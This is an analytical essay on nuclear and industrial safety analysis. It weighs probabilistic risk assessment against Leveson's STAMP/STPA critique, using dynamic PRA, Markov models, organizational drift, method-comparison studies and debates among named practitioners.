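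Suppose the pressure starts one step above normal. Each minute, the controller has a 90 percent chance of lowering it by one step, an 8 percent chance of leaving it unchanged, and a 2 percent chance of moving the vent the wrong way and raising it by one step. The upset ends if the pressure returns to normal, and the tank ruptures if it reaches three steps above normal. The shortest path to a rupture is two wrong moves in a row, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. Longer paths, such as a rise, a fall and two more rises, bring the total probability of a rupture to about 0.00048.

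The tree thus represents the feedback, including the controller's chance to correct its own mistake. The difficulty is that the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. If each step has three outcomes and no sequence ends early, ten steps give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences and twenty give about 3.5 billion.

One solution is to track states instead of sequences. Only four pressure levels matter in this example, and many sequences reach the same level at the same minute. The analyst can add the probabilities of those sequences and carry just four totals from each minute to the next. This method is called a Markov model. In *Dynamic PRA for Nuclear Power Plants*, an opinion paper for NRC staff, Siu considers such models fully mature.

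A Markov model gives the right answer only if the current state includes everything that affects the next step. Suppose the 2 percent is the chance that the sensor sticks at a low reading and stays stuck. The controller's first wrong move then leads to a second, and the chance of a rupture is about 0.022, or 45 times higher. To capture this, the state must include whether the sensor is stuck as well as the pressure level, and each such addition can double the number of states.

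Analysts doing conventional PRAs mostly avoid the problem by dealing with time before they draw the tree. Siu stresses that these PRAs do consider timing. For example, analysts simulate how long the plant can survive without power, then include an event such as "Power not restored within four hours". This works well when events follow a predictable order. But the analyst has to fix that order in advance, as Sandia National Laboratories' *Dynamic Event Tree Branching* notes, and this is difficult for a system that switches back and forth between states. In *Challenges and Opportunities to Implement Advanced Probabilistic Safety Assessment (PSA) Approaches*, Brinkman, Jeon and colleagues (2022) give the example of a safety valve that repeatedly opens and closes, and warn that representing this in ordinary trees can become too complicated to be practical.

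### Growing the tree by simulation

Dynamic PRA combines an event tree with a simulation of the physical process. The computer runs the simulation until something uncertain could happen, such as a valve sticking, then splits the run into branches and continues each one. The simulation, rather than the analyst, determines the order and timing of later events.

*A Visualization Technique for Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (O'Leary, Das and colleagues, July 2026) gives an example of feedback in a heated tank. The tank has three valves and a controller that must keep the water between 4 and 10 meters deep. The water must also stay below 100 °C, but the controller measures only the water level and can't detect a stuck valve. A stuck valve can change the water's temperature, which changes how likely the other valves are to stick, creating a feedback loop.

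The simulation covered 20 hours in 40 half-hour steps. The first step had seven branches, since any of the three valves could stick open or shut, or nothing could happen. With at most one failure per step and no repairs, there are about 490,000 possible sequences if none ends early. The program generated about 5,500, using the results of earlier runs to decide which branches to try next. The resulting tree had about 82,000 nodes, and the estimated chance that the water would go outside its limits was 0.0054. O'Leary and colleagues call this a relatively small analysis. They mainly describe software for zooming in on parts of the tree, because the whole tree is nearly unreadable.

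A reactor is far more demanding. *Development of a Station Blackout Benchmark Case Study*, by O'Leary, Nassar and colleagues at the same conference, proposed a standard test case in which a plant loses all its alternating-current power. The batteries may run out at any time between two and eight hours later, power may return at any moment, and each sequence needs its own run of a plant simulator. Researchers had been testing their methods on different cases, so it was hard to tell which method was worth the effort.

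The test case includes operators who fail to act, but not operators who take harmful actions. Siu considers harmful actions one of the main reasons to develop dynamic PRA, since a simulation can show what the crew sees as the accident unfolds. He points out that such actions contributed to all three major nuclear accidents. At Fukushima, for example, operators isolated a cooling system that needed no pumps. A method could therefore do well on the test case without making progress on the problem Siu most wants solved.

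Brinkman and colleagues report that a dynamic analysis of every sequence in a full plant model can be unmanageable, and that industry had not widely adopted the methods. They recommend dynamic PRA as a complement to ordinary trees, for questions where timing matters most. Much recent work is consistent with that advice or tries to make dynamic analysis more manageable. Idaho National Laboratory's *Dynamic Classical PRA* (2024) links a simulation tool to the software that solves conventional trees. *Dynamic Risk Assessment with Optimized Simulations and Automatic Sequence Generation* (Jo, Bae and colleagues, 2025) aims to make simulations of a station blackout more efficient. In Germany, *Making Sense of Dynamic PSA Results* (Eraerds, Mateos Canals and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to interpret the output.

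A simulation can help analysts find dangerous combinations of timing that nobody had listed, but only among the mechanisms included in the model. Siu describes a worker at one plant who stepped on a gas line to reach something higher up. The line broke, and an explosion and fire followed. To find that accident, a simulation would have to include the gas line and the possibility of someone standing on it. Siu also warns that more detail doesn't always make a model more accurate. A detailed model needs more inputs, such as how long a crew takes to complete an unfamiliar task, and some may be little better than guesses.

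### Drift toward danger

Brinkman and colleagues describe dynamic PRA as covering periods from seconds to tens of hours, but the critics are also concerned with changes that take years. Marais and Leveson, in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, argue that most accidents in complex systems follow a gradual move toward higher risk. People in different parts of an organization each try to save time or money, and together they create the conditions for an accident that none of them intended. They write that by 1984 the Bhopal plant had reached a state in which almost any unusual event could have caused a disaster. Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, likewise considers this "drift into failure" hard to model with methods that describe a system by its structure.

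Leveson describes such a drift as a set of feedback loops in her account of the loss of the orbiter *Columbia*. Successful launches raised expectations, which increased the pressure to launch more often. That pressure, together with budget cuts, reduced the effort spent on safety. No accident followed immediately, so the cuts seemed harmless and the pressure for more cuts grew. Over the decade before the accident, the Shuttle program lost 40 percent of its purchasing power. Leveson accepts that any accident can be described as a chain of events, but says that a chain greatly oversimplifies the causes of this one.

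A good safety record can hide a lot of drift. Suppose the chance of an accident at a plant is 1 in 10,000 in the first year and doubles every year as cuts accumulate. By the eleventh year it is about 10 percent, and a PRA from the first year understates it by a factor of about 1,000. Yet the plant had about a 90 percent chance of getting through the first ten years without an accident.

PRA can represent gradual change. An analyst can revise the probabilities each year and solve the trees again, or take the probabilities from a simulation of the organization, as Mohaghegh, Kazemi and Mosleh did with system dynamics. Some plants keep a "living PRA", which analysts revise as the plant changes, or a risk monitor, which recalculates the risk when equipment goes out of service. Vesely and colleagues can therefore reply that a PRA is valid only under its assumptions, and that its users must update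 it when those assumptions no longer hold.

Updating the model is a fair answer to the charge that the method is static, but it depends on someone noticing the change. Operators normally record that a pump is out of service. They are less likely to tell the risk analysts that training has become shorter or that experienced technicians have left. At Moerdijk, nobody followed up the change in the catalyst.

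In *Reassessing Nuclear Risk Assessment Using Marked Point Processes and Discrete-Event Simulation* (July 2026), Kee and Cheng agree with the critics that conventional PRA is too static, but they think this can make it too pessimistic about common-cause failures, because workers usually discover faults during tests and maintenance, and engineers then remove the cause before an accident can expose it. Kee and Cheng propose simulating failures, tests and repairs over a plant's life, which would let analysts see the effect of good or bad maintenance directly.

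This argument is convincing for a plant that keeps up its tests and acts on the results. It is much weaker for a plant in the kind of decline Leveson describes, because the organization may be cutting the work that would reveal the problem. For example, after NASA declared the Shuttle operational, it reduced several safety and quality groups, and some safety review panels disappeared.

Counts of incident reports can also mislead. Marais and Leveson recount that when the US Federal Aviation Administration gave pilots immunity for reporting near-collisions, the number of reports tripled. When it withdrew the immunity, the number fell to a sixth. The main change was in pilots' willingness to report, but an analyst who used the counts to measure danger would have concluded that flying had become three times as dangerous and then much safer.

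Leveson's *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators* proposes using STAMP to identify warning signs specific to a system, and designing a management structure to monitor them and respond. PRA users could monitor the assumptions behind their numbers in a similar way. If a PRA assumes that technicians test the relief valves every month, an inspector could find missed tests in the maintenance log years before the valves' failure record shows any change. Systems that change quickly, as AI models do, need more frequent checks. It also helps if the inspector doesn't report to the manager who would save money by skipping the tests.

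## What have comparisons of the methods found?

A fault tree can include a badly wired light or a misread gauge once someone has thought of it. Experiments could show which method leads analysts to think of more of these causes, but researchers have run few such experiments. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, describes three designs: comparing an analysis with what later happens to the system, checking which causes of past accidents each method would have found, and applying several methods to one system and comparing the results.

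### Collision warnings for aircraft

Leveson compared two methods on one system, TCAS II, because she had no access to the data that the other designs require. TCAS II warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, had already built a fault tree of it for the Federal Aviation Administration. The tree covered a single hazard, a near collision in midair, and had nearly 300 boxes for errors by the equipment, pilots and ground controllers. Leveson considered it the best fault tree she had seen for a complex system with a lot of software.

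She reports that STPA identified more unsafe control actions than the tree and explained them more fully. For example, MITRE's analysts included a pilot who takes the wrong action because of the traffic display, but they labeled this a human-factors problem and ended the branch there. An analyst using STPA would also ask what information on the display might be missing, wrong or misleading. Another branch ended with TCAS not issuing a message that the designers had replaced several years before the system's certification. The replacement, called a reversal, changes one pilot's instructions when the other aircraft doesn't follow the instructions it was given. The STPA analysis covered in more detail the reasons a reversal might not be issued.

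In 2002 two aircraft collided over Lake Constance after a pilot received conflicting instructions from TCAS and a ground controller and obeyed the controller. The fault tree for TCAS did not include this conflict, whereas analysts using STPA specifically look for conflicts between controllers, whether human or automated. Leveson cautions against giving this difference too much weight, because her team already knew about the accident.

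Leveson was judging her own method, and she supports her conclusion with examples rather than a count. MITRE's analysts also started, as STPA does, by listing the wrong actions each part of the system could take. They then stopped earlier, although the rules of fault trees did not require them to. Leveson accepts that much of an STPA analysis could be drawn as a fault tree, and that analysts could use STPA to generate one. She sees no reason to do so, because almost none of the boxes could be given a probability. Her comparison is evidence that STPA is better for finding causes, but it also supports the practitioners' view of what a tree can represent.

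Kim summarizes two more cases in slides about using STPA for subsea equipment. Japan's space agency tried STPA on an unmanned spacecraft and found everything the fault tree analysis had found, plus scenarios involving design flaws, software errors and hazardous interactions. In the United States, two people spent three months applying STPA to a missile defense system that had already been through standard hazard analyses. They found so many flaws that the military delayed deployment by six months to fix them.

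The missile defense result is impressive, but two capable people who spend three months re-examining a system will probably find something new with any method. To learn how much of the result was due to STPA, the military would have needed another pair to spend three months analyzing the same system with fault trees.

### Digital controls in nuclear plants

EPRI, which later sponsored the hybrid method HAZCADS, compared six methods of hazard analysis for digital controls. At a meeting recorded in the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013), its project manager, Ray Torok, said EPRI did this because engineers at power companies had told it that the traditional methods did not work as well as they wanted on digital equipment.

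In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a traditional method, analysts usually take each component in turn and ask what would happen if it failed. Torok said that this wastes effort on failures that don't affect safety. As a rough illustration, he suggested that analysts who first identified the accidents that matter might reduce a 1,000-page FMEA to 100 pages. He also pointed out that faulty software can be safe if engineers design the rest of the plant to cope with its faults. The subcommittee's chairman, Charles Brown, said that he had never seen anyone deliver code without errors, however much they had tested it, but that the systems had still worked.

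In a later update to the NRC, EPRI reported that no single method was sufficient. It recommended combining event trees, STPA and two forms of FMEA, one that works from components and one that works back from effects. Torok had also told the committee that EPRI still believed engineers could learn useful things by including digital controls in a PRA. EPRI's delegation included a John Thomas, apparently Leveson's co-author on the *STPA Handbook*, so an expert probably applied STPA in the comparison.

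Williams and Clark, in *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with Systems Theoretic-Informed Fault Trees*, describe how EPRI and Sandia National Laboratories evaluated the methods. The criteria included whether a method identifies failures specific to digital equipment and whether it prioritizes risks. STPA and fault trees each did well alone but better together.

Williams and Clark, who work at Sandia, tried the combination on a small laboratory system that pumps water through a cooling tank. The ordinary fault tree for the tank draining had seven basic events, and unsafe digital commands brought the number to 30. The larger tree had 176 cut sets, of which 12 contained only hardware failures, 68 were mixed and 96 contained only digital commands. (Williams and Clark also give the last figure as 120, but only 96 fits the total.)

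The increase from seven events to 30 overstates the number of new hazards, because several of the events are the same wrong command at different points between the operator's screen and the valve. A more useful result is that a fault in either the computer running that screen or a network switch could drain the tank by itself.

Weglian, Riley and Gibson (2023), in *Integrating Fault Tree Analysis with System Theoretic Process Analysis*, also conclude that combining techniques is probably best, and that STPA with fault trees showed the most potential.

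### An experiment with students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, came closer to a fair comparison. They randomly assigned 21 engineering and computing students at the University of Stuttgart to three groups of seven. The groups analyzed the controls for a train door, the anti-lock brakes of a car, and TCAS. Every group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once, each on a different system, so nobody could benefit from having analyzed the same system before. The students had two hours of training in each method and then two hours to list safety requirements for the software.

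| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements listed | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Average time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

STPA took the longest, but its users listed more requirements per minute, about 10 percent more than FMEA users and 45 percent more than fault tree users. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner found the differences in effectiveness statistically significant. But those differences are based on only nine lists, three for each method, because each group of seven students handed in a joint list.

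Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall", which normally means the share of all true answers that someone finds. But nobody knew the full set of true requirements here. The three shares add up to 100 percent, as they would if the total were just the three lists combined, so they show which methods produced longer lists, not how much each method missed. A long list can also include trivial items. The second row partly avoids this problem because it counts types of requirement, but the researchers took some of those types from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may favor STPA.

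The task also suited STPA, because analysts use STPA, but not fault trees, mainly to derive requirements. Abdulkhaleq has also written a book on using STPA in software development, so was not a neutral experimenter. Still, the groups had equal time and training, and the researchers did not choose the systems because of accidents that one method had failed to prevent. The result is reasonable evidence that STPA helps beginners think of more software problems, but it is little evidence about specialists who have built fault trees for 20 years.

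### A fire at a fertilizer plant

The evidence about experienced analysts in Leveson's 2026 article comes mainly from a comparison by Jamal and colleagues (2022) at a fertilizer plant. The plant's owners had commissioned a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a process and asks what would happen if it deviated from the design, for example if there were no flow in a pipe. The team included experts in several fields, its leaders had decades of experience, and independent reviewers checked the results. The team recommended 436 actions for the part of the plant that removes carbon dioxide.

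After the plant opened, it had a hydrogen fire, partly because the design didn't require the supply of seal gas to be cut off when a unit called the methanator shut down. None of the 436 actions covered this. A second team then applied STPA to the same system, using only information from before the plant opened and without knowing about the fire. According to Leveson, this team identified the causes and recommended the same corrections that engineers had made after the fire. The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, spent less than half the time, and knew the plant less well, although it could ask questions about the design.

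Both methods found physical problems such as blocked valves. The HAZOP team did not adequately consider missing logic in the automatic controls, conflicting commands from different controllers, or operators' mistaken beliefs about what the automation would do. Leveson's critique would lead one to expect omissions of this kind.

Because the STPA team didn't know about the fire, hindsight could not affect its analysis, but it could still affect the choice of plant. When a plant has had an accident, its original analysts usually either missed the cause or saw it and failed to get it fixed. A researcher who picks such plants will therefore tend to find that the original method did badly, whatever it was. A balanced test would also include plants that had an accident after their original analysts used STPA. John Thomas, who helped develop STPA, was apparently one of the study's authors.

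Leveson describes a bias in the other direction. She says that many published comparisons compare an experienced HAZOP team with STPA beginners, and that the system analyzed is often too simple to show what STPA can do. She considers the fertilizer study the most scientific comparison with HAZOP so far and says that such work in the process industry is only beginning.

Evidence that STPA outperforms HAZOP is also only indirect evidence about PRA. Chemical engineers often take the scenarios for a quantitative assessment from a HAZOP, so a flaw missing from the HAZOP will probably be missing from the assessment too. But a PRA team may also use accident records, fault trees and simulations. Other researchers have likewise compared STPA with methods other than PRA. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) compared it with FMEA in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, and *A comparison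 of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* (2021) compared it with functional hazard analysis.

### Hazards that PRA found

Supporters of PRA have their own case comparisons, and *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis, 2003) describes several. Apostolakis taught at MIT, like Leveson, and served on the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety.

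In one case, engineers used FMEA to identify 313 failure scenarios for the auxiliary power units of the Space Shuttle's orbiter, and put 106 of them on a list of critical items. An early PRA then attributed 99 percent of the probability of losing the crew or the vehicle to 20 scenarios, two of which were not on the list. The other 88 items on the list therefore accounted for at most 1 percent of the estimated risk. The PRA gave managers two more dangers to address and a much shorter list of priorities, which STPA doesn't provide.

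It isn't clear whether engineers using FMEA failed to identify the two scenarios or identified them and left them off the critical list. The 99 percent is also an estimate from the PRA, so if the analysts overlooked an important scenario, the 20 carried a smaller share of the real risk.

The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, the first large PRA of nuclear plants, identified a path by which radioactive material could bypass the containment building. Traditional analyses had missed it. The study also estimated that severe core damage would occur once in 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years, much more often than nuclear experts had assumed. Analysts carried out a PRA of the US Army's chemical weapons incinerator at Tooele while it was still under construction. They found that vapor from the weapons could build up and ignite in an airlock that fed a furnace. Engineers added a vent, and the operators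 limited how long anything could stay in the airlock.

These cases refute the idea that PRA only attaches numbers to known hazards. They don't show that PRA finds more than STPA, because they compared it only with older methods, and here too the newer method had the advantage of being applied second. Apostolakis admits that the PRAs of his time dealt poorly, or not at all, with software failures, safety culture, design errors and harmful actions by operators during an accident. Most of STPA's successes involve such causes, whereas the PRA of the Shuttle's power units dealt with machinery. Each side has therefore mostly reported tests on problems that suit its method.

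### How much the estimates differ

PRA does worse when researchers compare the numbers that different teams produce. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) reviewed benchmark exercises in which several teams assessed the same industrial plants with the same source data. The teams' estimates of how likely a gas release was to kill members of the public commonly differed by a factor of more than 1,000, and in some cases by as much as a million.

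If two teams' estimates differ by three orders of magnitude, one team might expect a fatal release once in 1,000 years and the other once in a million years. If the law allowed one in 100,000 years, the plant would fail by the first estimate and pass by the second. With a difference of six orders of magnitude, the estimates could be once in ten years and once in ten million years.

Rae and colleagues, then at the University of York, use these results to reject the general claim that PRA's totals are accurate enough to base decisions on. They looked for studies that contradicted the benchmark exercises and found none. If teams give answers this far apart, most of the answers must be wrong. Agreement would not have proved the teams right, since they could all have made the same mistake.

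But the teams could choose their own methods, so the exercises don't show how much two teams' estimates would differ if they followed the same detailed procedure. Estimates varied less in the NRC's second study of human reliability analysis, where several teams used the same method. Reactor PRAs also follow stricter standards and use better failure data than assessments of many chemical plants, so a thousandfold difference may be too pessimistic for reactors.

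Even reactor studies sometimes need more precision than this. Rae and colleagues cite an NRC study that compared five reactors with a target of 5 in a million a year for a person's risk of early death from an accident. The estimate for two of the reactors was 5 in 10 million, so they would have missed the target if the true risk was more than ten times the estimate. If another competent team could get a figure a thousand times higher, a tenfold range like the one Vesely and colleagues accept greatly understates the uncertainty.

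Operating experience rarely settles which team was right. If the true rate of fatal releases were one in 1,000 years, a plant would have a 96 percent chance of running for 40 years without one. If the rate were one in a million years, the chance would be 99.996 percent. A plant is therefore almost equally likely to run for 40 years without a fatal release under either estimate.

The Space Shuttle allows a better test because it flew many times and the risk on each flight was high. Apostolakis reports that an early PRA estimated the chance of losing an orbiter at between one in 230 flights and one in 76, with 90 percent confidence. When he wrote, NASA had lost two orbiters in 113 flights, or about one in 57. That is just above the range, but two losses are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. If the true rate were one in 76, the chance of at least two losses in 113 flights would be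 about 44 percent, and if it were one in 230, the chance would be about 9 percent.

Some older studies had put the chance of a loss as low as one in 100,000 flights. At that rate, the chance of two or more losses would be about 6 in 10 million. The flight record is compatible with the PRA and nearly rules out the older figure. Apostolakis doubts that the older studies went through the rigorous peer review that modern PRAs receive. The PRA's success would be less impressive if its analysts already knew about the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, because then only the loss of *Columbia* tested their prediction. The PRA also predicted losses of a whole vehicle with a fairly high accident rate, so its success doesn't show that analysts can estimate the chance of events thousands of times rarer.

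A PRA can still help engineers even if its estimate of total risk is poor. Rae and colleagues believe that PRA, done well, probably leads to safer designs, and they suggest that several teams with very different totals might each notice something worth fixing. But they found no controlled test of whether quantifying risks improves safety more than a similar analysis without numbers. Apostolakis's cases can't show whether it does, because nobody gave a comparable team the same time to look for hazards without estimating their probabilities.

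### Would two STPA teams agree?

The comparisons of STPA with MITRE's fault tree, FMEA in Stuttgart and HAZOP at the fertilizer plant did not include a similar test of repeatability. Three groups in Stuttgart used STPA, but each on a different system, and only one team used it at the fertilizer plant. So these studies can't show whether a second STPA team would have found the missing gas cutoff. Leveson lists trained analysts' ability to carry out the method among the subjects that need more research.

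Teams using STPA don't estimate probabilities, but they could still disagree about which scenarios exist. A manager who relies on one team's list needs to know how much another team would add to it.

Such a test would also give a rough estimate of how many scenarios both teams had missed. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios, another finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's scenarios. If it has also found about half of all the others, its 50 scenarios are about half of the total, so there are about 100. Together the teams have found 70, so about 30 have been found by neither.

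The same calculation would work for two teams using fault trees or HAZOP, so researchers could directly compare how much each method leaves out. They would have to decide when two differently worded scenarios are the same, and treat the result as a minimum because teams tend to overlook the same things. At Moerdijk, for example, two teams could have agreed on almost every scenario and both missed the reaction with the catalyst.

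## Does the critique attack a strawman?

Practitioners complain that critics describe PRA at its worst. Leveson has made a similar complaint about the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who contrasts an approach he promotes, called Safety-II, with what engineers do now to prevent accidents, which he calls Safety-I. She objected in 2020 that Safety-I, as he describes it, bears little or no resemblance to anything safety engineers have done for at least 70 years.

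Analysts who work on modern reactor studies would not recognize their work in parts of Leveson's account of PRA, especially the claim that they treat linked failures as independent. But other parts describe gaps that leading practitioners admit, and reviewers have found many of the same faults in real assessments.

### Who has answered whom

Few PRA practitioners appear to have answered Leveson directly. A 2002 letter by Vesely and colleagues comes close. They were replying to Jack Crawford, who had quoted Leveson's view that analysts ignore management errors because they can't measure them. But the letter appeared two years before Leveson's main paper on STAMP.

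In 2003, Apostolakis responded to public criticism of PRA, including criticism from citizen groups and in a newspaper article about nuclear-powered spacecraft. Some of the objections he answers are cruder than Leveson's. To the objection that analysts care only about the bottom-line number, he replies that he knows many analysts and none who work that way, and that very low probabilities make experienced analysts suspicious. To the objection that PRA leaves out "one technician's unbelievable stupidity", he replies that a crew has several members, and that PRA also leaves out acts of unbelievable intelligence, which occur frequently.

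Mosleh (2014), in *PRA*, asked whether the method had delivered on its promise and whether users get what they think they are getting. He proposed ways to address its "real and perceived shortcomings", a phrase that implies some of the criticism is mistaken. None of the paper's 13 references is by Leveson, but several describe models of organizations, digital controls and operating crews, subjects that Leveson says PRA neglects.

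*A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II* (Aven, 2022) addresses Leveson's debate with Hollnagel. Aven argues that the literature on these approaches pays only limited attention to risk, and that the concepts and methods of risk analysis would help people understand the approaches, decide when each is suitable, and apply them. He wants safety science and risk science to be more integrated. The paper criticizes what both sides of the debate leave out, but it does not defend fault trees against Leveson's charges.

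Practitioners have also questioned their own methods. Lloyd's Register Consulting's *Which way PRA* reports that the Fukushima disaster convinced many of them that they might have to change how they do PRA. The consultancy asked more than 50 risk professionals how to keep the method relevant. Respondents included Mosleh, Siu and one of the critics, Sidney Dekker.

### The offshore platform

Leveson's example of mutually exclusive initiating events is an oil platform whose collapse can start in the foundation, the jacket or the deck. It comes from Paté-Cornell (1990), *Organizational Aspects of Engineering System Safety*. Paté-Cornell calls the three initiating failures exclusive "by definition" because only one of them starts the accident. One failure can still lead to others. In her example, a wave overloads the jacket and triggers a blowout, which then damages the foundation. She also describes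 this as the model "in its simplest form".

Defining the events this way doesn't require the three parts to fail independently. Suppose a wave large enough to break all three arrives once in 1,000 years, and nothing else threatens the platform. The analyst expects the jacket to give way first in 60 percent of such collapses, the foundation in 30 percent and the deck in 10 percent. The three annual probabilities are then 0.0006, 0.0003 and 0.0001, which add up to the correct total of 0.001.

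An analyst who misunderstood the definition might add up the parts' overall failure probabilities, 0.001 each, and get 0.003, which is three times too high. If a structure collapses when any part fails, wrongly treating the failures as exclusive can only overstate the risk, but wrongly treating backup safeguards as independent can understate it by a factor of thousands.

Leveson still has a point about remedies. A stronger jacket would prevent none of the collapses, because the same wave would still break the foundation and the deck, but the model seems to show that it would prevent 60 percent of them. Even if the total is correct, an engineer needs to know what the failures have in common.

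The rest of Paté-Cornell's article is about such common causes. She argues that engineers trying to reduce risk tend to focus on technical solutions, partly because of how they analyze failures, although organizational errors are often the root cause. She therefore adds organizational errors to the PRA and estimates their effect on the platform's safety. Her model suggests that better design reviews would make platforms much more reliable, at about a hundredth of the cost of adding enough steel for the same improvement.

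Paté-Cornell and Bea (1992), in *Management Errors and System Reliability*, extended the analysis to errors in design, construction and operation. They found that only about 5 percent of the failure probability came from loads much higher than the platform's design loads, so an analysis that considered only such loads would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 20.

Leveson thus illustrated PRA's neglect of organizational factors with a passage from an article that tried to include them. Her discussion of PRA doesn't mention Paté-Cornell's organizational model. Instead, she discusses an older attempt to put management into fault trees, William Johnson's Management Oversight Risk Tree, which she considers to have ended up as a general checklist for auditing managers. By choosing that example and the simplest form of Paté-Cornell's model, she makes PRA look weaker than it was.

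But Paté-Cornell and Bea also support Leveson's description of ordinary practice. They write that PRAs often rely on the unstated assumption that builders followed the design and that the design met the specified standards.

### What Apostolakis concedes

Apostolakis lists four things that the PRAs of 2003 handled badly or not at all. His list matches most of Leveson's charges.

Apostolakis reports general agreement that analysts have adequate guidance for analyzing human errors in routine work such as maintenance. They do less well with a crew's failure to take a prescribed action in an emergency, and worse still with actions that make an accident more serious. PRAs also leave out the unusual measures that crews invent to limit the damage. This omission makes the estimated risk too high, so human factors don't always bias the result in the direction critics expect.

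Apostolakis's view of software is close to Leveson's. He praises analysts for not rushing to use models that treat a program as a black box and give it a failure rate based on dubious assumptions. Research at the time aimed to understand how software could fail rather than calculate how often. Protection against software errors still depended on traditional measures, such as extensive testing and using different programs for the same task.

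The third limitation of PRA that Apostolakis discusses is safety culture. Managers say they put safety first, but experience shows that this isn't always true. A bad culture is easy to blame after an accident, but nobody has found reliable signs for identifying one beforehand. Apostolakis writes that PRAs don't include the influence of culture on a crew's behavior and may not do so "for a very long time, if ever". Leveson's claim that there is no effective way to include it is hardly a strawman, since Apostolakis, a prominent defender of PRA, says much the same. Paté-Cornell, who had already modeled organizational errors, was more optimistic than either.

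The last item is errors in design and manufacturing, which matter most for equipment that must work in the unusual conditions of an accident. Apostolakis leaves these to traditional testing. He takes some comfort from an NRC study of plants' reports of departures from their approved designs. Only 1 percent of the violations reported in 1998 had any safety significance. This is encouraging about the errors that plants found, but it doesn't show how serious the undiscovered ones were.

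### The method and common practice

All six main charges are false if they mean that PRA cannot represent the cause in question. In the earlier examples, analysts put shared causes, misled operators, neglectful managers, bad wiring and faulty programs into trees or into models connected to the trees. Most of the charges are more accurate as descriptions of what analysts usually do.

| Charge | In common practice | What defenders concede |
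|---|---|---|
| Analysts treat linked failures as independent | Often true outside reactor studies; within them, true mainly of dissimilar equipment | Many statistical analyses assume independence, but good PRAs do not |
| Only one initiating event can start an accident | True of simple models, with little effect on the total | Nothing; the rule is a matter of definition |
| PRA neglects human error | Untrue of reactor studies, except for harmful actions during accidents | PRA handles errors during accidents badly |
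| PRA neglects management | Mostly true | Few PRAs model management explicitly, and none of the usual ones include culture |
| PRA neglects design errors | Mostly true of new systems | Most PRAs model only whether equipment runs |
| PRA neglects software | True in 2003; some newer nuclear studies include it | Nobody had a sound way to quantify it |

Judgments about common practice are uncertain because nobody has surveyed it properly. In 2014 Rae and colleagues knew of no research on the typical quality of risk assessments in particular industries. The available evidence comes from their own experience as reviewers, published reviews and a few comparisons with accident records.

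On independence, this evidence supports Leveson. Rae and colleagues say that mishandling dependence is the most common flaw they see in probability calculations. One real assessment put the chance that a mechanical containment system would fail at 1 in 10⁷². Its analysts assumed that 12 restraining bolts would fail independently, and multiplying 12 one-in-a-million probabilities gives that figure. No reactor analyst who followed the common-cause guidelines would make this assumption.

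Rae and colleagues also examined the criticisms in nine published reviews. Four reviews faulted an assessment for neglecting organizational failures, three for neglecting human error, and one for neglecting software. Five of the nine concerned subjects such as gluten in food or radon in drinking water, where software hardly matters. The two reviews that concerned complex machines, one of a reactor study and one of the Space Shuttle assessment, criticized how the assessments accounted for both people and organizations.

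Reviewers of the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* criticized its treatment of dependence, though Apostolakis credits it with demonstrating how much common-cause failures and human errors matter. An assessment can include a cause and still model it poorly, so showing that the cause appears in the model does not fully answer the critic.

Comparisons with accident records support the same conclusion. Rae and colleagues describe work by Suokas and Pyy, who compared hazard analyses of several chemical plants with what went wrong there over the following years. The analysts had missed a lot, especially management and design problems, and had done best with physical failures. The work covered hazard analysis in general rather than PRA alone, but a PRA team would usually have started from the same lists of hazards.

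*Quantitative Risk Assessments Are Useful but Have Limitations*, a more recent article in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, describes a mismatch between the risks that oil companies manage on paper and the situations their staff face. It proposes updating the assessments rather than dropping them.

### Risk-informed decisions

Apostolakis has another defense that would hold even if the four limitations he lists were permanent. He argues that responsible organizations never base a decision on PRA alone, and that their decisions are "risk-informed, not risk-based".

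A risk-based decision depends only on the risk estimate. Suppose a blast wall protects workers from the tank, and analysts use a PRA to estimate that the wall would save one life in a million years. A manager who relied only on that figure would remove the wall. In a risk-informed decision, the manager also considers traditional requirements such as defense in depth, which means having several layers of protection so that people remain safe if one fails. The manager might then keep the wall, because it would also protect against explosions that the analysts had not thought of.

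The NRC's 1995 policy statement called for more use of PRA, but only as a complement to the agency's existing approach and in support of defense in depth. Almost all the safety requirements at NASA and at the Army's chemical weapons incinerator were still traditional when Apostolakis wrote.

This is a strong reply to the charge that PRA overlooks causes, as long as engineers use PRA only to add precautions. They can then address any new danger it reveals, and the existing requirements still apply if it misses one. Apostolakis calls this use of PRA Phase 2 of an industry's experience with the method. In Phase 3, regulators also use PRA to relax requirements that seem to contribute little to safety. He dates the start of Phase 3 for American reactors to 1998, about 25 years after the first large study.

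An omission matters more in Phase 3, because a PRA that leaves out the one cause that makes the blast wall useful could now lead to the wall's removal. The requirements most likely to look useless in a PRA are those that protect against causes it omits. Regulators can still refuse to remove them, but Apostolakis concedes that there is no formal method for combining a PRA with the traditional requirements. The decision depends on the judgment of the people making it, and Leveson worries that a reassuring number will influence that judgment.

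### Telling good assessments from bad ones

Rae and colleagues accept that many criticisms of PRA concern poor work, but object that this is a useful defense only if people can recognize poor work. A manager who receives a risk estimate of one in a million needs to know whether to believe it before anything happens, and even decades without an accident would hardly show whether it was right. Rae and colleagues call telling good assessments from bad "a black art", and name Apostolakis as someone whose defense relies on it.

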